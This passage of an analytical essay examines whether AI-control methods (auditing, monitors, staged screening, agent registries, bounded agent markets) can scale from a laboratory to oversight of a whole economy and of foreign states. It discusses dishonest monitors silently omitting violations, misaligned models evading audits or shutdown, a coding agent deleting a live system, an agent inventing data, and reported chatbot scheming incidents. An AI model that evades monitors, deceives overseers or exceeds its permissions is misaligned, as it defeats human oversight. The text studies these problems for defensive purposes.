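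bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The agency's base rate is one in 10 million, so about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If the auditors read half the alarms in no particular order, they see about 50 of the 100 violations. The rest go ahead, nearly all because nobody read the alarm.

The monitor makes each audit almost a thousand times as productive as a random one, but the agency's q is still only about one half. Reading the most suspicious alarms first would raise q by an amount that depends on the ranking, and a carefully disguised project would probably not rank near the top.

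Halving the false-positive rate would bring the number of alarms roughly within the audit budget, but only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10 million harmless actions.

The laboratory can also use its 90 spare audits to check actions that the monitor did not flag, which is one of the few ways to find out what an untrusted monitor has let pass. The agency has no audits to spare. Suppose it set aside a tenth of its budget for random checks anyway, and its analyst was silently dropping half of the violations. The checks would find a dropped violation about once every 400 days, after about 20,000 omissions. The laboratory would also be slow to find one this way, but it would do so after only about 110 omissions on average.

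### Base rates in computer security

Intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins on computer networks, has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught both and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real.

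Catching more of the intrusions barely changes these percentages. At the lower false-positive rate, 58 per cent of alarms would still be real even if the detector caught only 70 per cent of intrusions.

An officer might have time to read 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that an officer who rarely found anything would soon start ignoring the alarms. He believed most operators would lose faith in a system even if only half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships.

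Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his example required, though a few came close. Those results are more than 25 years old, and he warned that his frequencies were assumptions. But the agency's task is harder than his example in one respect, because its base rate is 200 times lower. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. An economy in which AI agents carry out many of the transactions could have the same problem.

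### Why one catch is worth less in a society

The laboratory's 95 per cent figure is reassuring because all 300 attempts come from the same model. Once the auditors catch it, the developer can stop every copy, including any doing other jobs, and search the logs for what it did earlier.

Suppose instead that 300 unrelated actors each try once, with q still at 1 per cent. On average, the auditors catch three and miss 297. Arresting those three does not stop the others, who may not know the three exist.

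Even the laboratory is less safe than the 95 per cent figure suggests, because the model succeeds about 94 times on average before the auditors catch it or it completes its 300 attempts. Auditing 1 per cent of actions can protect a developer against harm that builds up slowly, such as many small acts of sabotage in a research project. It offers very little protection against an attack that has to succeed only once, and proposals for society-wide surveillance are mostly about attacks of that kind.

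Many real adversaries fall between these two cases. If the 300 actors belong to ten networks of 30 and act one after another, and anyone caught leads investigators to the rest of their network, the auditors have about a 26 per cent chance of breaking up each network. About 258 attempts still get through. A catch is worth more if it exposes a supplier that many groups use, or if the groups all rely on an AI system whose provider can block them together, and less if each group has downloaded a model that nobody can recall.

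*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws a similar distinction for AI agents. An organisation that governs every agent in a system has "unilateral reach" over all of them. It loses this when several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and in open environments no central authority governs the agents. A government is in a stronger position than a company in such an environment because it can make laws and arrest people, but each arrest stops only the people arrested.

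### Deterrence

A catch can also prevent violations by frightening other people. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector decides how often to check and the other party decides whether to break the rules. In the simplest version, a self-interested party has no reason to break them if

q × penalty ≥ gain.

If q is 1 per cent, the penalty must be at least 100 times the gain. A company that could gain $10 million by running an unlicensed project would have to face a fine of $1 billion, which it might be unable to pay. If the monitor raises q to 50 per cent, a fine of $20 million is enough.

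This is a good argument for the agency, which can keep ordinary companies honest without reading every alarm, as long as it makes cheating unprofitable. But a very effective deterrent may be hard to maintain politically. If nearly everybody complies, the audits find almost nothing, and a finance ministry looking for savings may want to cut them.

The argument fails for people who do not fear the penalty, such as Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". It might also fail for a company that expects its secret AI system to make it so powerful that no legal penalty could outweigh the gain. Laboratory control has a similar problem, since nobody knows how much the threat of shutdown or retraining would deter a misaligned model.

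Deterrence therefore helps most with the violators who are easiest to influence. For the others, the agency has to find the violation in time.

### Suspicious-activity reports in banking

Governments already run a very large system for flagging suspicious behaviour. In the United States, banks and other financial firms must report activity that might indicate a crime to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports.

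Most alerts inside banks never become reports. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by an industry body, found that the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4 per cent of reports. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

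These figures give some idea of how many alerts a working system produces for each one that investigators pursue. They don't show that the other alerts were false, since police may ignore a report about a real crime or follow up one about an innocent customer. Banks also pay for the system, so they have a reason to emphasise its waste.

They also suggest that the agency's audit budget in the example is generous. The banks in the survey employed over 14,000 people on this work, about one for every 1,100 alerts a year. At that rate, 500,000 audits a day would take roughly 110,000 people, though dedicated reviewers might work faster than the bank staff, who had other duties.

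A thorough examination takes longer than a first look at an alert. In a survey described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, banks put the average at 21.41 hours per report, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. Even at 1.98 hours per examination, the agency would need about 124,000 people working eight hours a day.

Public bodies that audit AI companies are likely to be far smaller. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates very roughly that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, which is a much narrower job than watching an economy. If 500 people shared the agency's 500,000 daily audits, they would have less than half a minute for each.

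A crude rule can produce a great many records, as the one for cash reports does. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. In 2023 alone, they accessed less than 3 per cent of those reports, including access through their own internal systems. The government set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent a year.

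An unread report can still be useful later. Government users searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. In 88.6 per cent of the cases that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year, the main subject already appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a filing. The reports seem to be more useful for adding information to a case than for starting one.

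The agency could use old alarms in a similar way. Once it had arrested one member of a network, unread alarms might lead it to the others, which would make the first arrest more valuable. Old alarms would do less to prevent a first catastrophe, because someone has to read the right one before the attack.

### Crying wolf

How governments treat the people who report can also affect the number of reports. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that sees a signal about each transaction and decides whether to report the transaction. If the government later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank, but it does not fine the bank for reporting innocent customers.

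Let α be the share of transactions that are money laundering and δ the probability that the bank's signal is right. If the bank reports only transactions with a bad signal, the probability that a reported one is money laundering is

αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)).

With α at 1 per cent and δ at 90 per cent, this comes to about 8 per cent. If the fines are so high that the bank reports everything to avoid them, the probability falls back to 1 per cent. The reports are then useless for choosing what to investigate, even though the bank's signal is as good as before.

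Takáts recommends smaller fines and suggests charging banks a fee for each report. He departs from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 proposal of maximal deterrence because the banks are informants rather than criminals. In the model, the best fine falls as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates more when the harm is greater, which already increases the bank's risk of being fined.

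A government that feared a catastrophe would be tempted to do the opposite and punish every missed warning severely. It could make the same mistake with its AI monitors, since a monitor trained mainly to avoid misses will probably flag more harmless activity.

Takáts notes that fines and reports had both risen in the United States while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen, which fits his model but could have other causes. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections. They found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority took action afterwards, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The difference might arise because an inspector can look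 at how a bank decides what to report, whereas the fine in Takáts's model depends only on what the bank missed. This suggests that the agency should inspect how its sources choose their reports.

AI could further increase the volume of suspicious-activity reports. A practitioner interviewed by Thomson Reuters in 2026 expects AI agents to produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones. That is one person's forecast, but banks that already prefer to report too much would have little reason to hold back once reports took less work to write.

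### How reviewers change under volume

So far the arithmetic has counted every real violation that a reviewer opens as caught. If reviewers recognise a smaller share of violations as their caseload grows, more audits may not catch more violations. For example, doubling the caseload gains nothing if reviewers then recognise 45 per cent of real violations instead of 90 per cent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the abilities its overseers need. People who have to approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. Automation bias leads them to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. They are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Over longer periods, they lose practice in the skills they would need if the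 system failed.

This is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns work other than overseeing AI agents. A smaller study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), interviewed 17 developers who use agents to write software. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight and relied on shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

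Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company, and interviews cannot show how many errors people missed. But most of the interviewees were experienced programmers checking work in their own field. A laboratory's auditors would often be similar, so its 100 audits a day may also amount to fewer than 100 effective ones.

The agency's reviewers would have a more monotonous job. A reviewer who read 20 alarms a day, one in 10,000 of them real, would see a real violation about once every two years (500 working days). Each alarm would probably come with the AI analyst's explanation, which could influence the reviewer before they looked at the evidence.

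Large volumes of alerts can overwhelm the people who review them, as happens in computer security. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71 per cent of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. Deciding whether a flagged case is a real problem also takes knowledge of the field, so an agency could not simply hire and train large numbers of people.

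Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to notice their own fatigue, and designing systems that make people stop and think at important points. The agency could also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the analyst's, and plant known violations among the alarms to keep reviewers in practice and measure how many they catch. All of this takes time, so the audit budget is smaller if it counts only the cases reviewers audit well, rather than every case they open.

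### Cheap screening

The main response to the problem of volume is to screen in stages, with cheap monitors first and expensive ones later, so that only a few cases are left for people. Shah and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind scheme that works this way.

The AI company Anthropic has greatly reduced the computation needed to screen conversations with its own Claude models. Its constitutional classifiers are AI systems that read these conversations and block attempts to get dangerous help. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 per cent in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The next version starts with a probe that uses very little computation and reads Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional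 Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the stronger classifier and the whole system refused 0.05 per cent of real queries.

If the agency achieved the same rates, 55 million of its billion daily actions would go to the second stage, and 500,000 would still be flagged at the end, which is exactly the number its reviewers can read. The match is a coincidence, since the audit budget is invented, but the calculation shows that staged screening could reduce the alarms to a number that a very large staff could handle.

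The agency would find these rates hard to reproduce. Anthropic can read Claude's activations because it runs the model, but a shipping company has nothing comparable for the agency to read. Anthropic's system can also act on a flag without asking a person, because a wrong refusal usually does the user little harm. Freezing a company's accounts by mistake can ruin the company, so a person has to check first. Even if the 500,000 flagged actions included every real violation, only one in 5,000 of them would be a real violation.

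Combining several signals about the same party can raise the share of alarms that are real by much more. The monitor in the example is 990 times as likely to flag a violation as a harmless action, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 990. After one alarm, the probability that the party is violating the rules is about one in 10,000. After two it is about 9 per cent, and after three about 99 per cent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem, that one alarm may be weak evidence against a user when few users are attackers, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond.

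These figures depend on the alarms being independent, but Kohli and others have found that AI monitors often make the same mistakes. Waiting for more signals also takes time that the agency may not have.

A second screening stage can still help when its errors overlap with the first stage's. Suppose that it wrongly flags a tenth of the first stage's false alarms, a hundred times as many as it would if their errors were independent. About 100,000 false alarms remain, along with 98 real violations if each stage misses 1 per cent. The reviewers could read them all and have 400,000 audits left over. About one alarm in 1,000 would be real, ten times the proportion after the first stage alone, but reviewers would still find it hard to stay attentive.

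Staged screening can fix the shortage of reviewers, but AI systems would then make almost all the decisions. People would see about one action in 10,000, selected by monitors that the agency cannot fully trust, and each stage would be another place where a dishonest monitor could let something through. The agency could use its spare audits to check the rest at random, but as the earlier calculation showed, this would find a hidden omission very slowly. Reviewers would therefore have little independent knowledge of what the monitors discard.

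Another way to reduce the number of audits needed is to monitor fewer actions. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes AI agents closely and others lightly. The agency could do the same across the economy. Suppose that half of the 100 daily violations involve advanced chips or controlled biological materials, and that only 1 million daily actions involve either. If the agency monitored only those actions, the same monitor would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 50 true ones. About one alarm in 21 would be real, and about 50 reviewers could read them all at 20 alarms each per day.

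The agency would catch about as many violations this way as it did by watching everything and reading half the alarms. It would miss the rest, including any attack that used only ordinary materials, as the bomb in Bostrom's example does.

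## The assumption of a controlled environment

The audit figures are based on the assumptions that the monitor covers all of the country's billion daily actions and that a reviewer who recognises a violation can prevent the harm. Both assumptions are roughly true in a laboratory, because the developer owns the computers on which everything happens, but they would not hold for the agency.

### Four powers in the laboratory

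Control over an environment combines four powers, and an overseer can have some of them without the others.

A developer sees every relevant action its model takes, because the model can act only through tools that the developer provides. This lets the developer apply test results to everything the model does. For example, if auditors catch 90 per cent of realistic planted attacks, they can expect to catch a similar share of real ones.

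The developer can also trust the logs, because the model cannot alter the software that writes them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one. Nobody noticed until someone analysed the logs. If the agent had written those logs itself, the invention might never have been discovered.

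Catching a harmful action can prevent the harm because the developer can block or undo the action. A proposed code change takes effect only after the monitor has scored it, and a programmer can reverse it later if the monitor was wrong. The developer can also stop every copy of the system, so its attempts end the first time it is caught.

For a single attempt, the first three powers combine with the monitor's skill in a simple product:

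q = s × r × d × b.

Here s is the probability that the attempt falls within the overseer's view, r the probability that its record is accurate enough to reveal it, d the probability that the monitor and reviewers recognise it, and b the probability that they can act before the harm occurs. Each assumes the earlier steps succeeded. In a laboratory, s, r and b are close to 1, so q is almost equal to d, which a developer can measure by planting attacks.

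Suppose the agency's s is 0.8, its r is 0.9 and its b is 0.7. Its q then cannot exceed about 0.5, even if the monitor and reviewers never make a mistake. If they recognise only half the violations, q falls to about 0.25.

This assumption has failed even inside laboratories. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. OpenAI disclosed one such incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of it. But a developer that discovers such a failure still owns the models and can switch them off.

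A system can also perform differently once it leaves its developer's premises. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the model and the oversight tools, the results in its own offices were much better. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is only an anecdote, but the paper identifies a related weakness in the European Union's AI Act. The Act tacitly assumes that people can set clear bounds on a system when they deploy it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. That assumption is harder to sustain for agents that plan and adapt over long periods.

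### Private computing and encryption

Much of what the agency wants to see happens on machines it cannot inspect. When a cloud company hosts an AI model, at least one firm receives the usage data. But *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that this data is difficult to collect at scale if individuals and small companies run open-weight models on their own hardware, because the hosts are small and scattered.

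Large organisations can be just as hard to see into. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some of the most consequential uses of AI happen out of public view, where developers can use unreleased systems to automate research. Researchers still lack even basic measures of how far this automation has gone. The kind of secret project the agency is looking for would be an internal use like this.

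Encryption also limits what an agency can learn. The agency may see that two companies exchange data, and how much, but not what the data contain. The Singapore Consensus also describes confidential computing, which aims to keep even the hardware's owner from learning what a customer is running unless the customer chooses to share proof. A government could demand a way in, but banks, hospitals and the agency itself rely on the same protection, and criminals could exploit any weakness the government introduced.

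The relevant measure is s, the share of violations the agency can see, which may be much lower than the share of all actions it can see. If 95 per cent of activity passes through systems the agency can read, but half of the violations take place in the other 5 per cent, s is only 0.5. A developer can estimate its coverage by checking the list of tools it has given the model, but the agency cannot calculate s from its own data because the data do not include the violations it missed.

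### Records written by the watched parties

The agency's analysts read accounts, customs declarations and payment records, many of which the parties under surveillance wrote themselves. A company that hides a project from the agency will presumably leave it out of its accounts.

Comparing a company's declarations with sales records and electricity use works best when the parties who keep the records have different interests. An electricity company, for example, wants to be paid, so it has its own reason to record consumption accurately. Such comparisons help less when the firms all belong to one group, or when buyer and seller both want to hide the sale.

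An organisation's records can also mislead its managers. Bollinger and colleagues consider an AI agent that has legitimate access to an institution's systems and gradually pursues its targets in ways nobody intended. In their hypothetical, a defence ministry's logistics system reroutes supplies according to its assessment of threats, and its explanations satisfy the officials who question it. The ministry discovers the damage only when fighting starts and forward positions run short. A search for unauthorised access would not have revealed the problem, because the ministry had authorised the system's access.

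Gaps in the record also make it harder to check the agency's own AI analysts. A developer can compare its monitor's report with a complete log of the watched model's actions, but the agency has no such log to show whether an analyst deliberately left something out.

### Physical and irreversible acts

In a laboratory, an AI's action can be held until it is approved. Most of what people do in an economy requires no permission, so the agency usually learns of an act when it is under way or finished.

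To prevent the harm, the agency has to find a sign of it, have a person confirm the sign, obtain any legal authority it needs, and act. If this takes four days, the agency can stop a shipment that spends ten days at sea but not an upload that takes an hour. Faster detection helps only if the other steps speed up too.

Some acts also have no remedy. A bank can often reverse a payment, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. The Singapore Consensus similarly warns that releasing a model's weights spreads its risks internationally and irreversibly.

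Even when software's changes can be reversed, they can do damage before anyone reviews them. Bollinger and colleagues cite an incident in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A coding agent was given a routine bug to fix, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The company owned the system and could have required approval first, so it had far more control than a government has over a stranger's agent.

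A government can recreate the laboratory's waiting period for selected acts. Customs officers can hold a shipment, banks can delay a transfer, and DNA synthesis companies can check an order before filling it. An agency veto suits these acts because the number of cases is manageable and the delay is tolerable, but an economy could not function if all of its billion daily actions had to wait.

### Systems that no single authority can switch off

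The agency can shut down a data centre inside the country, but it may not know where else the same AI system is running. Copies may have different owners or be in different countries. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

Stopping an agent does not stop the parts of a task it has delegated to other agents. An overseer therefore has to track every part that any agent has delegated, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety*.

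The effect on the safety claim can be large. Suppose that a catch ends the adversary's attempts only with probability t, because other copies may carry on. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from (1 − q)/q to

(1 − q) / (qt).

With q at 0.5, the laboratory expects one success before it stops the system. If t is 0.2, the agency should expect five.

Legal authority may not be enough either. Bollinger and colleagues observe that institutions adapt their procedures to an AI system's outputs, which makes overriding the system difficult and disruptive. If an alarm has a one-in-ten chance of being right, a minister might reasonably refuse to switch off the system that schedules hospital deliveries.

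### Looking for loss of control from outside

Researchers have developed many ways to track AI systems through society, such as watermarks on a model's outputs and tools that infer which model another was derived from. But the Singapore Consensus says it is inherently hard to stay thoroughly aware of AI use and of agents online. It also reports large gaps between the methods that exist and those in use. It argues that methods adversaries can evade may still be useful, as fingerprints are in forensic science.

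In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues proposed a monitoring capability that would use open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The proposal draws on 14 expert interviews and lists 12 kinds of observable trace. How much an outsider can see depends heavily on where an agent runs.

| Type of agent | Where it runs | What an outsider can observe |
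|---|---|---|
| Company agent in the cloud | An environment that the company manages | Almost nothing, unless a mistake or unapproved use exposes data |
| Agent built into commercial software | A vendor's product with many client organisations | The vendor's general security and any list of components it publishes |
| Hybrid agent | Tools on a local machine, reasoning at a cloud provider | In principle, connections to known AI providers |
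| Fully local agent | The operator's own hardware | Close to nothing, apart from occasional traces in public code |

Hybrid agents offer the best prospect for detection because they rely on a frontier model and usually have to send each reasoning step to one of a few providers. One interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". However, so many ordinary developers use the same providers that only traffic of unusual scale or timing would stand out.

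Several interviewees were sceptical about near-term threats from agents on consumer hardware, because the models that run there reason poorly. One estimated that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors. This is reassuring about individuals with laptops, but a company that can afford sixteen such processors can run a capable model privately.

The most substantial evidence behind the proposal comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Its researchers analysed more than 183,000 transcripts of chatbot conversations that people had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving users or circumventing safeguards. There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, although some of that increase could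 reflect more use of AI or more sharing. The method can find misbehaviour that laboratory tests miss, but only if a user notices it and publishes the transcript, which people working on a secret project are unlikely to do.

Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources cannot, on their own, detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They had no confirmed incident against which to validate their framework. Some interviewees doubted the basic approach. One thought it futile to separate agents' activity from people's, and recommended using the same security practices for both. An engineer said that years of attempts to flag anomalies automatically had never really succeeded, and that human-written signatures of known threats had worked better. Such signatures are of limited use against new kinds of attack.

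Open-source monitoring would therefore let the agency see slightly more but give it no new power to intervene. Its main advantage may be that a group outside government could do it without access to the agency's data and compare its findings with what the agency reports.

### Agent identities

A government could also try to make more of the environment resemble a laboratory. A modest step would be to require AI agents to identify themselves. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an unforgeable digital identifier and listing it in a central directory with the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The owner would also be accountable for any agents that the first one helped to create.

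Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry as part of an architecture they designed. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

Identities mainly make the record more trustworthy, because investigators can connect an action to a person or a company. They also make it easier to stop an agent, since the directory's operator can revoke its credentials. But they reveal little about what the agent is doing.

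Owners have to register their agents, and banks, websites and other businesses have to turn unregistered agents away, because otherwise a missing credential has no consequence. The Singapore Consensus finds more agreement on standards for attribution than on other infrastructure for agents, but compliance is uneven. Some popular agent systems ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may access.

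An agent without an identity would lose access only to the businesses that check for one. Many such agents would probably be harmless. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already use AI agents without official approval, often without their directors' knowledge, though they give no measurement. If a million harmless agents were unregistered through carelessness, and ten secret projects each ran one unregistered agent on purpose, about one unregistered agent in 100,000 would belong to a secret project.

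The rule could still help once the agency suspects a particular company. Failure to register is much easier to prove than intent to cause a catastrophe, so it could give inspectors a lawful reason to intervene early.

### Shared activity logs

Identities are more informative when someone can connect them to a history of actions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger that lets participants add entries but not remove them. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so anyone checking the ledger can detect the change.

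This partly restores the ability to trust the record. Investigators could trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it. But the ledger protects only what participants have entered. Its code can't correct a false entry or detect an action that nobody logged.

Bollinger and colleagues propose a community database to which developers could choose to contribute logs that outsiders normally cannot see, from agents on their own machines. They acknowledge that a malicious operator would not contribute, and one interviewee thought even ordinary companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily.

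Governments can compel some of this sharing. The UK's statistics office can legally require businesses to submit specific data, and the EU's AI Act makes companies document serious incidents, as Stein and colleagues note. Compulsion brings in reluctant companies, but a secret project that is already breaking the law has little reason to comply. The agency might find such a project only through the logs of someone who dealt with it, such as a supplier.

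A shared log would therefore be most useful after a first arrest, as the agency's old alarms were. It should cover the businesses that a hidden project would need most, even if it leaves out most of the economy.

### Bounded agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* goes further and proposes building a controlled environment large enough for a market. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely perform, might first emerge from many less capable agents working together. Testing each agent separately might miss this, so the researchers want to govern how the agents interact.

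The proposed market would keep agents apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents could reach the outside only through defined channels that overseers monitor and can close. If activity became dangerous, "circuit breakers" could slow a few agents or, in the extreme case, pause all non-essential activity. Agents would also have to deposit money before taking on high-stakes tasks, and would lose it if an overseer found their conduct malicious or negligent.

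Inside such a market, an overseer would regain much of each of the four powers. The proposal might make a large group of agents easier to govern than a single powerful AI system, because overseers would regulate visible transactions instead of trying to interpret one system's internal reasoning.

The main difficulty is what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The market has economic value only if it can affect the real world, but every channel to it is also a possible route for harm. They suggest that people review consequential outputs before these take effect, but admit that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Many of the other measures are also undeveloped in practice, and they recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses.

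A market of this kind needs an operator, independent overseers, and agent owners who accept safety checks. Safer agents may be slower and more expensive, so their owners could lose business to careless competitors. Safety certificates might offset this by letting owners charge more for certified agents. Tomašev and colleagues also want international standards so that misaligned agents have no safe havens. Such standards depend on what other states agree to and can verify.

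Those who stay outside the market avoid its controls but lose its customers and services. A secret project that relies on many outside suppliers might therefore be unable to stay outside, but the loss might hardly affect one that has its own chips, staff and data.

A bounded market could still make outsiders easier to find by narrowing the search. Suppose that 95 per cent of the country's billion daily actions move inside the market, but 90 of the 100 daily violations remain outside. The agency could then run its original monitor on only the other 50 million actions. The monitor would produce about 50,000 false alarms and 89 true ones, so about one alarm in 560 would be real, compared with one in 10,000 before. With 500,000 audits available, the agency could check every alarm.

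This is probably the best argument for rebuilding control at the scale of a market, but it assumes the agency can see what happens outside. If the remaining activity moves to private computers, the monitor has far less to read, and the improvement may disappear.

The market would also create new dangers, because its central directory and its power to halt agents would be valuable to anyone who wanted to dominate the economy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a collective of AI agents, might capture this infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon. Some of the overseers would be AI systems, because agents interact too quickly for people to follow, so the government would need reasons to trust those systems too.

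### The cost to privacy

Almost every way of restoring control makes more of people's lives observable. Stein and colleagues note that people expect their use of AI to be private and may put personal information into their requests. When an agent shops, books appointments and answers messages for someone, a complete log of its actions is close to a diary. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act does not adequately protect personal data when agents carry it between different parts of a person's life.

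Stein and colleagues recommend asking people to consent to donating their data, or analysing anonymised data. Both methods suit research into how a society uses AI, but they are harder to use for catching violators, because people planning an attack will not consent and the agency eventually has to identify whoever it wants to stop. The agency could screen records without names and ask a court to reveal an identity only when the evidence was strong. This would protect most people if the court had time to examine each request properly.

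The number of false alarms roughly measures the intrusion. In the agency's original scheme, reviewers conduct 500,000 audits a day, or about 180 million a year, nearly all of harmless actions. The narrower scheme, which covers only advanced chips and controlled biological materials, would produce about 365,000 false alarms a year and so expose far fewer innocent people.

Some safeguards against cheating conflict with privacy. A permanent ledger is hard to tamper with, but it preserves information that a person may later have good reason to delete. Companies also have reasons for secrecy, because data on where and how customers use AI can reveal business opportunities to competitors. A large store of sensitive records would also attract thieves.

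Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the market's monitors keep some thresholds secret, because advanced agents would probably learn to stay just below any limit they knew. This seems reasonable for software in an artificial market. If the agency treated citizens the same way, they would not know which lawful behaviour might prompt a visit from an inspector, and a court would struggle to judge whether the criteria were fair.

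## Watching foreign states without authority over them

The agency can get a warrant at home, and a company that ignores it is breaking the law, but the agency has no such authority abroad. A foreign government can refuse entry to inspectors, hide a facility, and arrest people for spying if they report on it. It can also retaliate if another country tries to stop a project by force. According to an article in Lawfare, information about a nuclear-armed state may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. The agency therefore loses much of all four powers of control. It sees less, has less reason to trust the records, and can rarely block an act or shut down a system.

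The agency's AI analysts also become harder to check. An inspector can visit a warehouse in the capital if an analyst reports that it is full of advanced chips. If the warehouse is in a rival country, the officers may have only the satellite images that the analyst has already interpreted for them.

### Covert intelligence and inspection by consent

A state can watch another state with or without that state's cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls these cooperative and unilateral verification. Unilateral methods include satellite imagery and intelligence operations. In cooperative verification, a "Prover" tries to show that it is following an agreement, and a "Verifier" examines the evidence.

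The main advantage of covert intelligence is that the watched state did not choose the evidence. A spy may see a building that an official tour leaves out. But a government often cannot publish what a spy has told it without exposing the spy, so other countries have to take its word. The spy's access can also end suddenly. Invited inspectors can publish their findings, but they see only what the host has agreed to open.

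Unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of a country's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but they are much less useful for finding out what the chips are computing. A data centre running a shopping assistant could look identical from orbit to one training a dangerous system. Harack and colleagues accept that espionage and cyberattacks can reveal important facts, but doubt that these can give reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

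### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence that does not require a rival to consent to inspections. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other would destroy it in return. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains and criticises the proposal.

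The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all the others. Its rivals would therefore watch its progress and, if it got close, sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missiles. Because every state expects this response, none would make an open bid for dominance. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires rivals to act before a project succeeds, so they have to know about it in time.

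The condition for deterring a company with fines changes slightly here, because sabotage also takes away the gain. Let G be what a state would gain from a successful bid, L what it would lose if rivals sabotaged the bid, and q the probability that they detect it and stop it. The bid is not worth making if

q ≥ G / (G + L).

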